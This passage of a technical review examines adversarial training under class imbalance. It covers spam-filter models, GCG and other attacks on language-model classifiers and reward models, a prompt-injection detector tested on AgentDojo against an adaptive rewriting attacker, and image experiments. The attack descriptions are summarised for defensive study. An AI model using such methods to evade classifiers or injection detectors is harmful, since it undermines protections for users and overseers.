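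With equal classes, only the first term remains, so the threshold falls from 0 to −0.25 and recall under attack rises from 69% to 77%, the intended effect of adversarial training. With 10% spam, the second term outweighs the first, so the threshold rises from 1.10 to 1.21 and recall under attack falls from 27% to 24%.

| Filter trained on 10% spam | Threshold | Clean recall | Attacked recall | False-positive rate on unchanged mail |
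|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.10 | 46% | 27% | 1.8% |
| One-sided adversarial training | 1.21 | 41% | 24% | 1.3% |
| Two-sided adversarial training | 2.20 | 12% | 4% | 0.07% |

The loss is far smaller than in the two-sided case, even though the spammer's attack is the same in both. Most of the loss in the last row comes from preparing the filter for changes to legitimate mail that no spammer would make.

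Comparing the new threshold with the ordinary one shows when the benefit turns into harm. The new threshold is higher when

$$L > \frac{m(2m-e)}{s^2}.$$

For $m = 1$, $s = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 1.5, so one-sided adversarial training lowers attacked recall when spam makes up less than 18% of the training data. A stronger attack ($e = 1$) raises this threshold to 27%. Better separation between the classes ($m = 2$, $e = 0.5$) lowers it to about one message in 1,100.

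An engineer does not know $m$, $s$ or $e$, but can check the condition by measuring the ordinary filter's recall on clean and attacked spam. The condition holds exactly when the two recalls add up to less than 100%. This follows from the symmetry of the normal curve, because the condition is equivalent to the ordinary threshold lying above $m - e/2$, midway between the average scores of unchanged and attacked spam. At 10% spam the recalls add up to 73%, and adversarial training does harm. With equal classes they add up to 153%, and it helps. In this model, an ordinary filter that already misses much of the rare class at its default threshold is a warning sign. The rule depends on the normal curves and the fixed shift, so it is at best a rough guide for a real filter.

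These results assume that training replaces every spam message with its attacked version, whereas text augmentation usually keeps the original too. Suppose the training data hold 100 spam and 900 legitimate messages, and an engineer adds one rewritten copy of each spam message. The best threshold falls from 1.10 to 0.75, attacked recall rises from 27% to 40%, and the false-positive rate rises from 1.8% to 4.0%. The improvement in recall comes entirely from the extra spam examples, since plain duplicates of the 100 spam messages would produce the same threshold to two decimal places, and therefore the same recall. Rewriting makes no difference here because spam makes up 18% of the enlarged data, close to the share at which the effects of rewriting cancel out.

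### In one dimension, only the threshold changes

Training in this model changes only the threshold, so all three filters in the table rank messages identically. Moving the two-sided filter's threshold from 2.20 back to 1.10 reproduces the ordinary filter, with its 27% attacked recall and 1.8% false-positive rate.

The benefit with equal classes is just as superficial. One-sided adversarial training raised attacked recall from 69% to 77%, but also raised the false-positive rate from 16% to 23%. Lowering the ordinary filter's threshold by 0.25 would have had the same result without adversarial examples. In one dimension, adversarial training neither helps nor harms at equal false-positive rates, whatever the class ratio.

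The same holds for filters with more than one feature. Dobriban and colleagues consider classes whose features all have the same spread and vary independently, under an attack limited in total length. They show that for any classifier, including a deep neural network, there is a linear classifier that does at least as well on both clean and attacked errors. It scores messages by their position along the line between the two class means. The best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier can therefore use the same score with different thresholds. Their worked example has 20% positives and otherwise the same values of $m$, $s$ and $e$ as above. The best threshold is 0.69 for clean error and 1.39 for attacked error, and every useful compromise lies between them.

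Adversarial training can do more than adjust the classifier's threshold only when some features are easier to attack than others. Otherwise, it has the same effect as adjusting the threshold directly but takes more computation.

### A feature the attacker cannot change

Suppose the filter has two features with unit variance. The first might measure typical spam vocabulary. Its mean is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, and a spammer can lower its value by 1.5 by choosing other words. The second might measure something about the sending account, with means of $\pm 0.5$, and the spammer can't affect it. The filter computes a weighted sum of the two features.

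For independent features with equal variance, the best weights are proportional to the distance between the class means on each feature. In ordinary training, the distances are 2 for vocabulary and 1 for the account, so the weights are in the ratio $(2, 1)$ and the filter relies mainly on vocabulary. The attack lowers the average vocabulary score of spam to $-0.5$, only 0.5 above that of legitimate mail. In one-sided adversarial training, the distances are therefore 0.5 and 1, so the weights become $(0.5, 1)$ and the filter relies mainly on the account.

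The separation between the classes is the distance between their mean scores, measured in standard deviations of the score. For weights $w$ and distances $\delta$, it equals

$$\frac{w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}.$$

On attacked spam, the old weights give a separation of $(2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1)/\sqrt{5} = 0.89$ and the new ones give 1.12. On unchanged spam, separation falls from 2.24 to 1.79 because the filter now relies less on its most informative feature. This trade-off differs from a shift in the threshold, because no change to the old filter's threshold would make it rank attacked messages as the new filter does.

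The weights depend on the distances between means and on the variances, not on the class shares, so the filter learns to rely more on the second feature whether spam is 50% of the data or 1%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a two-sided attack and any number of features, including correlated ones. In their formula for the best robust linear classifier, the class shares affect only the constant term.

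The threshold still depends on the class proportions. When 10% of messages are spam, the same retraining can look harmful or helpful depending on what the engineer does afterwards.

| Two-feature filter, 10% spam | False-positive rate | Clean recall | Attacked recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% | 55% | 11% |
| One-sided adversarial training, threshold as trained | 0.6% | 23% | 8% |
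| One-sided adversarial training, threshold reset | 1.8% | 38% | 16% |

Adversarial training lowers attacked recall from 11% to 8% at the threshold learned in training. If the threshold is then lowered until the filter flags as much legitimate mail as it did before adversarial training, attacked recall rises to 16%. Adversarial training therefore improved the weights but raised the threshold too far. If an experiment on a skewed dataset reports only recall at the default threshold, readers cannot distinguish this case from one in which the filter learned nothing useful.

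Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, describe how the same shift of weight happens during training. Their model has strong features, which differ a lot between the classes, and weak features, which differ only a little. The perturbation size lies between these two differences, so an attack can on average reverse the weak features but not the strong ones. They prove that each step of training with a perturbation in that range increases the weight on the strong features, reduces the weight on the weak ones, and does not increase the error under attack.

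### Different attack sizes for each class

The one-sided and two-sided cases belong to a single family. If training lowers every spam score by $e_+$ and raises every legitimate score by $e_-$, the best threshold is

$$t = \frac{e_- - e_+}{2} + \frac{s^2L}{2m - e_- - e_+}.$$

In *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training*, Zhou, Yang and Wu (2023) analyse a model with many equally informative features. They show that ordinary training already gives the smaller class a larger error on clean inputs. They prove that adversarial training with equal perturbations for both classes widens this gap on both clean and attacked inputs, and harms performance on the smaller class. The proof in their supplement states that two constants are positive when their own formula makes them negative, but the conclusion still holds.

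Their main interest is in unequal perturbations. They hold the perturbation of the majority class at $\epsilon$ and vary that of the rare class. Under a condition on the imbalance ratio $V$, they prove that a larger perturbation for the rare class lowers its clean and attacked errors and raises those of the majority. With $d$ features, each with means $\pm\eta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition is

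$$V < \exp\!\left(\frac{d(\eta-\epsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is a demanding condition when the classes overlap. For one feature with $\eta = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it allows a ratio of at most 1.13, which means at least 47% spam. The condition is sufficient across the whole permitted range of perturbations, so a particular increase could still help when it isn't met. At 10% spam, however, raising the perturbation of spam from 0.5 to 0.6 while legitimate mail stays at 0.5 moves the threshold up from 2.20 to 2.39 and reduces recall further. The extra perturbation moves spam lower, but it also brings the classes so close together that the odds against spam have the larger effect on the threshold.

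When the classes are further apart, a larger perturbation for the rare class can cancel the imbalance completely. Zhang and colleagues give the sizes that bring the threshold back to the midpoint, where both classes have the same error. In the one-score model, their result becomes

$$e_+ = m - \sqrt{(m-e_-)^2 - 2s^2L}, \qquad e_- < m - s\sqrt{2L}.$$

For 10% spam, $s\sqrt{2L}$ is about 2.10, so no perturbations satisfy the requirement when $m = 1$. When $m = 3$ and the perturbation for legitimate mail is 0.5, the perturbation for spam must be 1.64, more than three times as large. The remedy can be used with filters that separate the two classes well, but these filters have the least need for it.

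Zhou and colleagues also consider moving the majority class in the opposite direction, away from the boundary. They call the resulting examples anti-adversaries because each change makes an example easier to classify. If training lowers both spam and legitimate scores by 0.5, the distance between the classes stays at 2 and the threshold drops from 1.10 to 0.60. At 10% spam, recall on attacked spam then rises from 27% to 46%, and the false-positive rate on unchanged legitimate mail rises from 1.8% to 5.5%. Moving the ordinary filter's threshold would give the same numbers, as with every other result for a single score. Experiments are needed to show whether class-specific perturbations achieve more than that in trained networks.

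### When one class is harder than the other

Adversarial training can put one class at a disadvantage even when the classes are equally common. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies two equally common classes with means of $\pm\eta$ on every feature, where one class has $K$ times the standard deviation of the other. The more widely spread class is harder because more of its examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary. The paper proves that, compared with the best ordinary linear classifier, the best robust one has a larger clean error on the harder class and a smaller clean error on the easier class.

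The reason is similar to the one for rare classes. A two-sided attack pulls both means towards zero, and where the classes now meet, the compact class is much denser than the spread-out one. The classifier reduces its total error by misclassifying more examples from the harder, spread-out class in order to misclassify fewer from the easier, compact one.

In one example, the two classes have a single feature with means of $\pm 2$ and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the attack has size 1. Adversarial training raises the harder class's clean error from 12% to 19% and lowers the easier one's from 4.8% to 1.3%. It also raises the harder class's attacked error from 25% to 35%, so it is counterproductive for that class even though the class makes up half the data. A similar disparity in a balanced set of photographs motivated the analysis. There, adversarial training raised the clean error by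 23.5 percentage points for cats and 4.3 for cars, but it reduced the attacked error of both.

The effect of rarity is hard to isolate because the class to be caught may well be both rarer and more varied than the other. Spam covers many products and frauds, and toxic comments range from slurs to veiled threats. In that case, rarity and variety would push the boundary in the same direction. If legitimate mail is the more varied class, the two effects would partly cancel. Only an experiment that changes the class ratio while keeping the same kinds of messages can separate them.

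### What the models leave out

All these results describe the best classifier for a known distribution, as if the training data were unlimited. The models therefore show the effect of a class's share of the data but not of its absolute size. For example, 10% spam gives the same threshold in a collection of 100 messages as in one of 10 million. With only ten spam messages, the estimate of their average score would typically be off by about a third of a standard deviation, which is large compared with an attack of half a standard deviation. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) analyses how accurately a robust classifier can be learned from a limited sample of this kind of data. The difficulty depends on a signal-to-noise ratio that takes the attack into account. Training needs more data when the attack leaves less separation between the classes,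 which is a further problem for a class with few examples.

The models in which one class is more common than the other assume that both classes have equal spread, and Xu and colleagues' model with unequal spread assumes that the classes are equally common. When the spreads differ, a single threshold is not the best rule, even for classifying by a single score. The more varied class is more likely at both extremes, so the best ordinary classifier would assign very high and very low scores to that class and middle scores to the other. Restricting the analysis to linear classifiers excludes this rule, because they use only one threshold.

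Deep networks must also learn the features themselves. The two-feature filter is given a reliable feature and only has to weight it, whereas a network may have to learn such a feature from the few positives in its training data. If there are too few, it may memorise them instead. Adversarial training could then worsen the network's ranking of messages, and resetting the threshold would not fix that. The finding that class shares do not affect the weights holds for the best linear classifier of normally distributed data, but may not hold for a network trained on an imbalanced sample.

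Finally, a spammer does not shift every message by the same small amount, because replacing one word can change a score greatly or hardly at all, and in some messages no word can be replaced without changing the meaning. A more realistic model lets the attacker change a limited number of features by any amount. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) studies such an attacker, who overwrites selected features with random values that carry no information about the class. No classifier can then do better than the best one that uses only the untouched features. If a spammer could do this to the vocabulary feature in the example above, the filter would have to rely on the account feature alone, with a separation of 1. That model still treats features as numbers that vary independently, but the words in a sentence constrain one another, so an attacker who replaces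 one may have to change its neighbours too.

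## Experiments on text: when adversarial training helps

The mathematical models predict that adversarial training raises recall under a one-sided attack when the two classes are equally common. Researchers report large gains in several laboratory experiments on text with roughly equal classes, but the results depend heavily on how they trained and attacked the classifier.

### Film reviews, spam and passwords

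He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained classifiers for three two-class tasks: sorting IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, separating spam from legitimate mail in the Enron email collection, and deciding whether two passwords match. They made each classifier by further training an existing language model (Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, Qwen with 3 billion or Llama with 8 billion) on 20,000 examples of the task.

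The original IMDB collection has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. He et al. removed very short and very long texts, leaving 22,446 of the 25,000 training reviews. The smaller class therefore still made up at least 44% of the training set. The original Enron collection has about 17,200 spam and 16,500 legitimate emails, a ratio of 1.04. The length limits removed 29% of the training emails, which could have shifted the ratio considerably if most of those emails came from one class. For the password task, the dataset statistics list 25,000 generated examples but don't break them down by class.

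The attacker in these tests adds ten tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, to the end of a text. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) improves these tokens one at a time. In each round, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements, tries 128 of them and keeps the one that raises the loss most. In testing, GCG ran for ten rounds. A cruder attack, RandomToken, tries up to 500 random endings. Both attacks are two-sided, meaning that they raise the loss on whichever label is correct.

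He and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training:

- R2D2 is a form of text augmentation. It keeps a pool of texts altered by GCG, adds new ones in every round, and draws 80% of each round's training examples from the pool.
- Embedding perturbation takes ten gradient steps per example, with a mixing weight equivalent to $\alpha = 1/3$.
- Latent adversarial training shifts the numbers that the network computes at an intermediate layer instead of the embeddings at its input. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5.
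- Low-rank latent training, the researchers' own proposal, is a cheaper version that leaves the original network unchanged and trains only a small correction to one layer.

The table gives the share of 100 test texts that each classifier labelled correctly before the GCG attack and incorrectly after it.

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | Embedding perturbation | Latent | Low-rank latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
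| IMDB, Llama 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| IMDB, Qwen 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| IMDB, Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Enron spam, Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 11% | – | 29% | 8% |
| Passwords, Pythia 1.4B | 92% | 4% | – | 88% | 52% |

Adversarial training made nearly all of these classifiers much harder to attack. Their clean accuracy afterward was between 94% and 100%, never more than five points below that of the undefended classifier.

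With 100 test texts, differences of a few points mean little, but the drop in attack success from 96% to 8% on the spam dataset is far too large to be chance. Although the attack tried to change verdicts in both directions, the drop must include a large improvement on the spam messages themselves. If half of the test emails were spam, the attack on the undefended filter failed on at most 4 of those 50 messages. After low-rank training, the attack changed the filter's verdict on only eight emails in all, so it failed on at least 42 of the 50 spam messages.

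The figures for R2D2 are probably too favorable. It trained on GCG attacks of 11 or more rounds, while the test attack had only ten. According to He and colleagues, the training and test attacks also used the same reserved set of texts, so R2D2 may have trained on altered versions of the texts used to test it. The methods that shift internal numbers don't have this advantage, because they never train on GCG endings.

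### Transfer between attack types

The password task shows that adversarial training can give little protection against attacks that differ from those used in training. Latent training reduced GCG's success rate only from 92% to 88%, while R2D2, which trains on GCG's own output, reduced it to 4%. He and colleagues note that the password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changes them far more than it changes a film review. They conclude that small shifts in a network's internal numbers prepare it poorly for such a large change in the text.

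Moving the added tokens had a milder effect. Low-rank training on IMDB protects the last part of a review, and it cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 26% when the tokens came at the end. The rate fell from 58% to 34% when they came nine tenths of the way through, and only from 26% to 24% when they came at the beginning, where even the undefended classifier was fairly resistant. The classifier makes its prediction from the last token, so changes far from the end influence it less.

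A weaker attack can also succeed more often than a normally stronger one. After low-rank training of Qwen, GCG succeeded 26% of the time and RandomToken 38%. He et al. suspect that the random endings exploit the model's remaining tendency to classify negative reviews as positive. A success rate pooled over both classes would hide a weakness like this, which lies mainly in one class.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, examined transfer more systematically, using models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes. Some rank search results by relevance, while others, called reward models, score a chatbot's answers by quality. Attacks on reward models are usually meant to raise a rejected answer's score above that of the preferred one. Reward models come closest to a balanced two-class task, because each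 training example pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer, whereas each example for the search models had one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones.

For most attack types, training adds a penalty whenever an altered text scores higher than its original. Tamber and colleagues then let each attack edit a text for up to 512 steps, with up to 256 candidates per step. The table shows attack success rates for reward models they trained in different ways. "Simple edits" are changes such as swapped letters and duplicated words. In the fourth column, a language model suggests replacement words that fit the context. In the last column, the attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

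| Training attacks | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fitting word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
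| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on an attack worked best against that same attack. Protection carried over between simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, which both make many small local changes, but less from either of these to inserted sentences. Training on all the attack types except paraphrases gave broad protection without clearly reducing accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The model trained this way chose the preferred answer in 62.9% of them, against 63.3% for the model without adversarial training.

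No training method stopped attacks that swap in words that fit the context, but combined training raised the average number of edits an attack needed from 49 to 83, counting each failed attack as 512 edits. Tamber and colleagues consider the number of edits more informative than the success rate, because an attacker allowed enough edits almost always succeeds.

A search model trained on inserted sentences became almost immune to them, with the attack's success rate falling from 21.1% to 0.2%. But it became slightly more vulnerable to gradient-guided swaps, which its training hadn't covered. Their success rate rose from 97.9% to 100%, and they needed an average of 52 edits instead of 62.

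These results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues. In their IMDB test with Llama, embedding perturbation cut GCG's success from 97% to 8%, whereas in the reward models it cut the success of gradient-guided swaps only from 95.3% to 92.7%. But GCG was limited to 1,280 candidate texts (ten rounds of 128 trials), with changes confined to ten added tokens, while the search by Tamber and colleagues allowed about 131,000 candidates and changes to any part of the answer. Tamber and colleagues also used a single gradient step in training, where He and colleagues used ten. Both differences would make embedding perturbation look better in the IMDB test, and Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller attack budgets can make a defence look misleadingly strong.

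Training on paraphrases did little for the reward models but worked well for the detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. The attacker was a language model that rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt as feedback. Without a detector, the attacker achieved its goal in 52.5% of cases on the AgentDojo benchmark. The ordinary detector reduced this to 8.0%, and training on paraphrases with $\alpha = 0.05$ reduced it to zero.

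The results probably differ because the researchers trained and tested the models differently. The detector learned to label paraphrased instructions as malicious, and its attacker also paraphrased. The reward models learned only to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, but their attackers swapped letters and words or inserted sentences.

The detector's other form of adversarial training, which shifts sentence vectors, also protected it well against rewriting, with attack success falling to 2.1% at the same $\alpha$. Training attacks therefore don't have to be real text. The shifts may have worked well here because a fixed encoder turns every sentence into a vector before the classifier sees it, so rewording an instruction affects the classifier only by changing that vector. A classifier whose training updates every layer from the words to the output might not benefit in the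 same way.

### Attacks that work on the current classifier

The case for iterated retraining depends on the idea that old attacks stop being useful as the classifier changes. He et al. provide indirect evidence of this. To save computation, their low-rank method calculates training perturbations on a thinned copy of the network and applies them to the full one. In the Pythia test, GCG succeeded against 26% of the IMDB reviews with no thinning, 33% with a quarter of the units in certain layers removed, and 89% with half removed. The undefended classifier's rate was 97%.

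All the perturbations had the same permitted size, but those from the heavily thinned copy no longer pointed in directions that harmed the full network, and training on perturbations that barely affect a classifier gives it almost no protection. The choice of units mattered as much as their number: when the researchers removed a random quarter instead of the quarter with the least influence on the loss, GCG succeeded 95% of the time.

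However, the perturbations don't need to match the current classifier exactly. On Enron spam, perturbations from the copy with a quarter of its units removed worked better than those from the full network, leaving GCG with a success rate of 8% instead of 26%. The malicious-instruction detector is a clearer exception. Its paraphrases stayed fixed during training, yet they protected it about as well as vector shifts recalculated for every batch. The paraphrases didn't target any particular weakness of the detector, so they were less likely to go out of date.

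### Human attackers and the survival of labels

In an older experiment, reported in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) updated the attacks by hand. They built a classifier to flag continuations of short stories in which someone gets hurt. Injuries occurred in about 2.5% of the continuations a language model wrote. The researchers added more examples with injuries to the training data, but this was not a test with balanced classes.

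Contractors looked only for injuries that the classifier missed. They started from a passage that described an injury and edited it until the classifier failed to flag it. Their editing tool helped them insert or replace words, highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, and reran the classifier as they typed. Another contractor then checked that the edited passage still described an injury. For the final comparison, the researchers randomised the order in which each contractor attacked the classifiers, so that practice would not favour one of them.

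Contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to defeat the original classifier and 26 minutes to defeat one trained on several thousand of their earlier attacks. The adversarially trained classifier did no worse on ordinary continuations. Iterated retraining is meant to make classifiers progressively more robust, and later classifiers did withstand most of the passages that contractors had written against earlier ones, while earlier classifiers failed on most of the passages written against later ones.

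Doubling the effort is still a modest obstacle, since a contractor could find about 18 successful attacks in eight hours instead of 37. The researchers later said their first public account of the project was too positive for such weak results. They thought a larger model and more attacks would help, since their classifier had 304 million parameters and they had only about 4,900 labels from the tool-assisted attacks. They also suggested letting attackers supply artificial inputs that need not correspond to any real text. Other researchers later developed latent adversarial training, which uses a version of this idea.

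The second contractor's check kept wrongly labelled passages out of the training data. Without it, a passage edited until nobody was hurt would have been labelled as an injury and taught the classifier to flag harmless text. The automated studies rely on other safeguards. Adding ten meaningless tokens to the end of a long review doesn't change its opinion, so the label stays correct without a check. The malicious-instruction detector's developers relied on their instructions to the paraphrasing model and labelled every usable rewrite as malicious.

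Some of those rewrites may have been harmless. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, the agent completed 20.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when the detector had trained on paraphrases, compared with 41.5% when it had trained on vector shifts. Mislabelled rewrites could explain this, because they would teach the detector to delete harmless requests. But paraphrases also vary more than small vector shifts do, which could have the same effect even with perfect labels.

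Correct labels therefore remain the least tested of the conditions for success. None of these experiments compares the same classifier trained on checked and unchecked examples. TaeBench made this comparison with toxic comments, and checking the examples made little difference.

### How much clean data to keep

The malicious-instruction detector provides the most detailed evidence on the mixing weight. Most of its 24,665 training examples are benign, but the class-balanced loss gives the two classes equal weight. The table shows the agent's results on AgentDojo, averaged over three types of task, with the detector trained on shifted vectors or on paraphrases. The attack success figures are for the adaptive attacker that rewrites its instructions.

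| $\alpha$ | Tasks completed, shifts | Tasks completed, paraphrases | Attack success, shifts | Attack success, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 57.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 57.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 50.5% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 24.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 41.5% | 20.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ gave almost all of the security benefit. Putting more weight on paraphrases beyond that did not improve security against this attacker, and it halved the number of tasks completed.

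The averages hide large differences between types of task. At $\alpha = 0.05$, paraphrase training eliminated successful attacks on banking tasks and left task completion at 56%, the same as without adversarial training. On travel tasks, the same detector also eliminated successful attacks, but only 4.3% had succeeded to begin with, and task completion fell from 50% to 12%. The researchers recommend choosing $\alpha$ separately for each use.

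On AgentDyn, a benchmark with tools and tasks that the training data didn't cover, the trade-off was worse. Paraphrase training with $\alpha = 0.01$ lowered attack success from 8.6% to 6.5%, but task completion fell from 36.7% to 26.1%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent completed only 3.3% of its tasks.

Some of the drop in performance on AgentDyn may be unrelated to the adversarial examples. Even at $\alpha = 0.001, where these examples contribute almost nothing to the training loss, task completion fell to about 27% and attack success rose to more than 10%. The detector at $\alpha = 0$ is the original one, without the three extra passes through the data that all the others received. The experiment did not include a detector given three extra passes on unchanged data alone, which would separate the effect of further training from that of the attacks.

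On AgentDojo, adversarial training stopped more adaptive attacks than changing the original detector's threshold did. The attack succeeded between 7% and 8% of the time at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while adversarial training reduced the success rate to 2% or zero. Adversarial training evidently changed how the detector scored rewritten instructions relative to these thresholds. A threshold far below 0.25 might still have stopped more attacks, though it is unknown how many fewer tasks would have been completed.

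R2D2 maintained high clean accuracy in the tests by He and colleagues even though 80% of its training examples were adversarial. One likely reason is that each of those examples contained a complete, ordinary text followed by ten odd tokens, so the classifier still trained on normal reviews and emails. The attack also altered texts of both classes, so odd tokens did not indicate either class. In the detector's training, by contrast, only malicious sentences changed, and every new variant widened the range of text that the detector learned to remove.

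The measures of success also differ. A few more mistakes lower a film-review classifier's accuracy only slightly, but an agent can fail a whole task because the detector deleted one necessary sentence. If the detector has a 1% chance of wrongly removing each benign sentence, independently of the others, a document of 50 benign sentences stays intact only 61% of the time.

R2D2 could also make clean accuracy collapse. To prevent this on Llama, He and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value they used for the other models. The lower learning rate may be one reason why R2D2 protected Llama less than the other models.

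### Capacity and model size

Mądry et al. argued for images that a classifier that has to withstand attacks needs to learn more than one that handles only unchanged inputs. The low-rank method allows a direct test of this on text, because its rank limits how many independent directions the correction can use. He et al. ran Llama on IMDB and varied only the rank.

| Rank | Clean accuracy | GCG success |
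|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 94% |
| 16 | 97% | 87% |
| 32 | 98% | 56% |
| 64 | 98% | 15% |

All four versions classify ordinary reviews equally well, so clean accuracy doesn't show whether a correction is too small to resist attacks. A large enough correction is still tiny compared with the model. Even at rank 64, it has only about half a million trainable parameters, or 0.0066% of the total.

The effect of overall model size is less consistent. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2024) ran GCG against Pythia models of different sizes and measured how quickly its success rate rose as the attacker used more computation. On IMDB and spam, the rise was generally slower for larger models. On the password task and another artificial task about word length, size made little difference. A larger model has presumably learned more about reviews and email from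 its general training, but that knowledge helps little in comparing passwords.

He and colleagues reused three of these tasks, the RandomToken attack and the R2D2 procedure with newer models. Without a defence, models of all three sizes were vulnerable on IMDB, where GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time. After latent training, GCG succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 14%, 10% and 2% from smallest to largest. Low-rank training showed the same pattern, with rates of 33%, 26% and 15%.

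With R2D2 the order was reversed, and GCG's success rate rose from 19% on the smallest model to 35% on the middle one and 58% on the largest. Training lasted four rounds for Pythia, seven for Qwen and five for Llama, and the learning rates differed. The models also come from different developers, who trained them on different data. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a larger model does not guarantee a more robust classifier when adversarial training is limited.

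## Image experiments that vary the class ratio

The two-class models predict that adversarial training lowers recall of a rare class when the attack changes both classes. Most of the text experiments above used classes of roughly equal size, so they cannot test this. Researchers have tested it more directly with images. They take a balanced photo dataset, delete most of the training images in some classes, and train networks on the rest. The other classes and the test images stay the same, so any change in the results comes from the deletions.

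Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by a limited amount, usually 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. Deleting images from a class makes it rarer than the others but also leaves the network fewer examples to learn from, so experiments need to separate these two effects.

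### Rare classes that disappear

In an early experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues (*Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, 2021) kept all 5,000 training images in five CIFAR-10 classes and only 50 in each of the other five. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on this set, once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training. The ordinarily trained network correctly labelled about 40% of unchanged frog images and 60% of unchanged truck images. The adversarially trained network labelled none of either correctly, with or without an attack, and its accuracy was zero on three of the five rare classes. Average accuracy on unchanged images was about twice as high for common classes as for rare ones after ordinary training, and 16 times as high after adversarial training.

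Wang and colleagues repeated adversarial training with other class ratios. In "stepped" sets, five classes are common and the other five are all equally rare. In "exponential" sets, each class is smaller than the one before it by a constant factor. The table shows average accuracy on the five larger and the five smaller classes. The figures for the larger classes are calculated from the published overall averages.

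| Training set | Clean, larger classes | Clean, smaller classes | Attacked, larger classes | Attacked, smaller classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped, ratio 10 | 85.9% | 40.6% | 59.7% | 14.2% |
| Stepped, ratio 100 | 85.6% | 9.0% | 59.2% | 1.6% |
| Exponential, ratio 10 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 49.1% | 26.8% |
| Exponential, ratio 100 | 73.8% | 23.0% | 47.7% | 6.2% |

In the stepped sets, cutting the rare classes from 500 images each to 50 hardly affected the common classes but reduced accuracy under attack to almost zero on the rare ones. At the same ratio, the exponential sets are less imbalanced, because only the smallest class is cut by the full ratio. At a ratio of 100, the five smaller classes have between 50 and about 390 images each. The gap between common and rare classes also varies between runs. On the stepped set with a ratio of 100, clean accuracy in the table is 9.5 times as high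 on the common classes as on the rare ones, not 16 times.

### Rarity or too little data

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, separated the effect of the class ratio from that of the amount of data. They compared adversarial training on a skewed version of CIFAR-10, on the full balanced set, and on a smaller balanced set with the same total number of images as the skewed one. The smaller balanced set gave lower accuracy than the full set in every class because it had less data. On the skewed set, accuracy fell from the common classes to the rare ones, both with and without an attack.

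The common classes were harder to attack after training on the skewed set than after training on either balanced one. Extra data cannot explain this for the largest class, which has 5,000 images in both the skewed set and the full set. The network had learned a bias towards common classes, which protects their images because an attacker has to overcome it.

The same bias toward common classes makes images of rare classes easier to attack. *Alleviating the Effect of Data Imbalance on Adversarial Training* (2023) found that, during training on skewed CIFAR-10, a network labelled most adversarial examples as common classes. This is weak evidence on its own, since most of the training images belonged to common classes. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) also finds that networks tend to misclassify images of rare classes as common ones.

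Part of the accuracy loss comes from the thresholds, as in the one-score model. Wu and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, without retraining it, lowered the scores of the common classes relative to those of the rare ones. This raised overall clean accuracy from 62.3% to 74.3%, close to the 77.2% of an ordinarily trained network without the correction. It did little for robustness, raising accuracy under AutoAttack (a combination of several strong attacks) only from 28.2% to 30.5%.

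Comparing one class with another can be misleading because some classes are harder to defend however many training images they have. When Wu and colleagues trained on balanced CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was clearly lowest for birds, cats and deer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) finds that cats remain the least robust class in a skewed set, even though they have far more training images than the classes after them. Comparing two training methods on the same class avoids this problem.

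### Why reweighting is not enough

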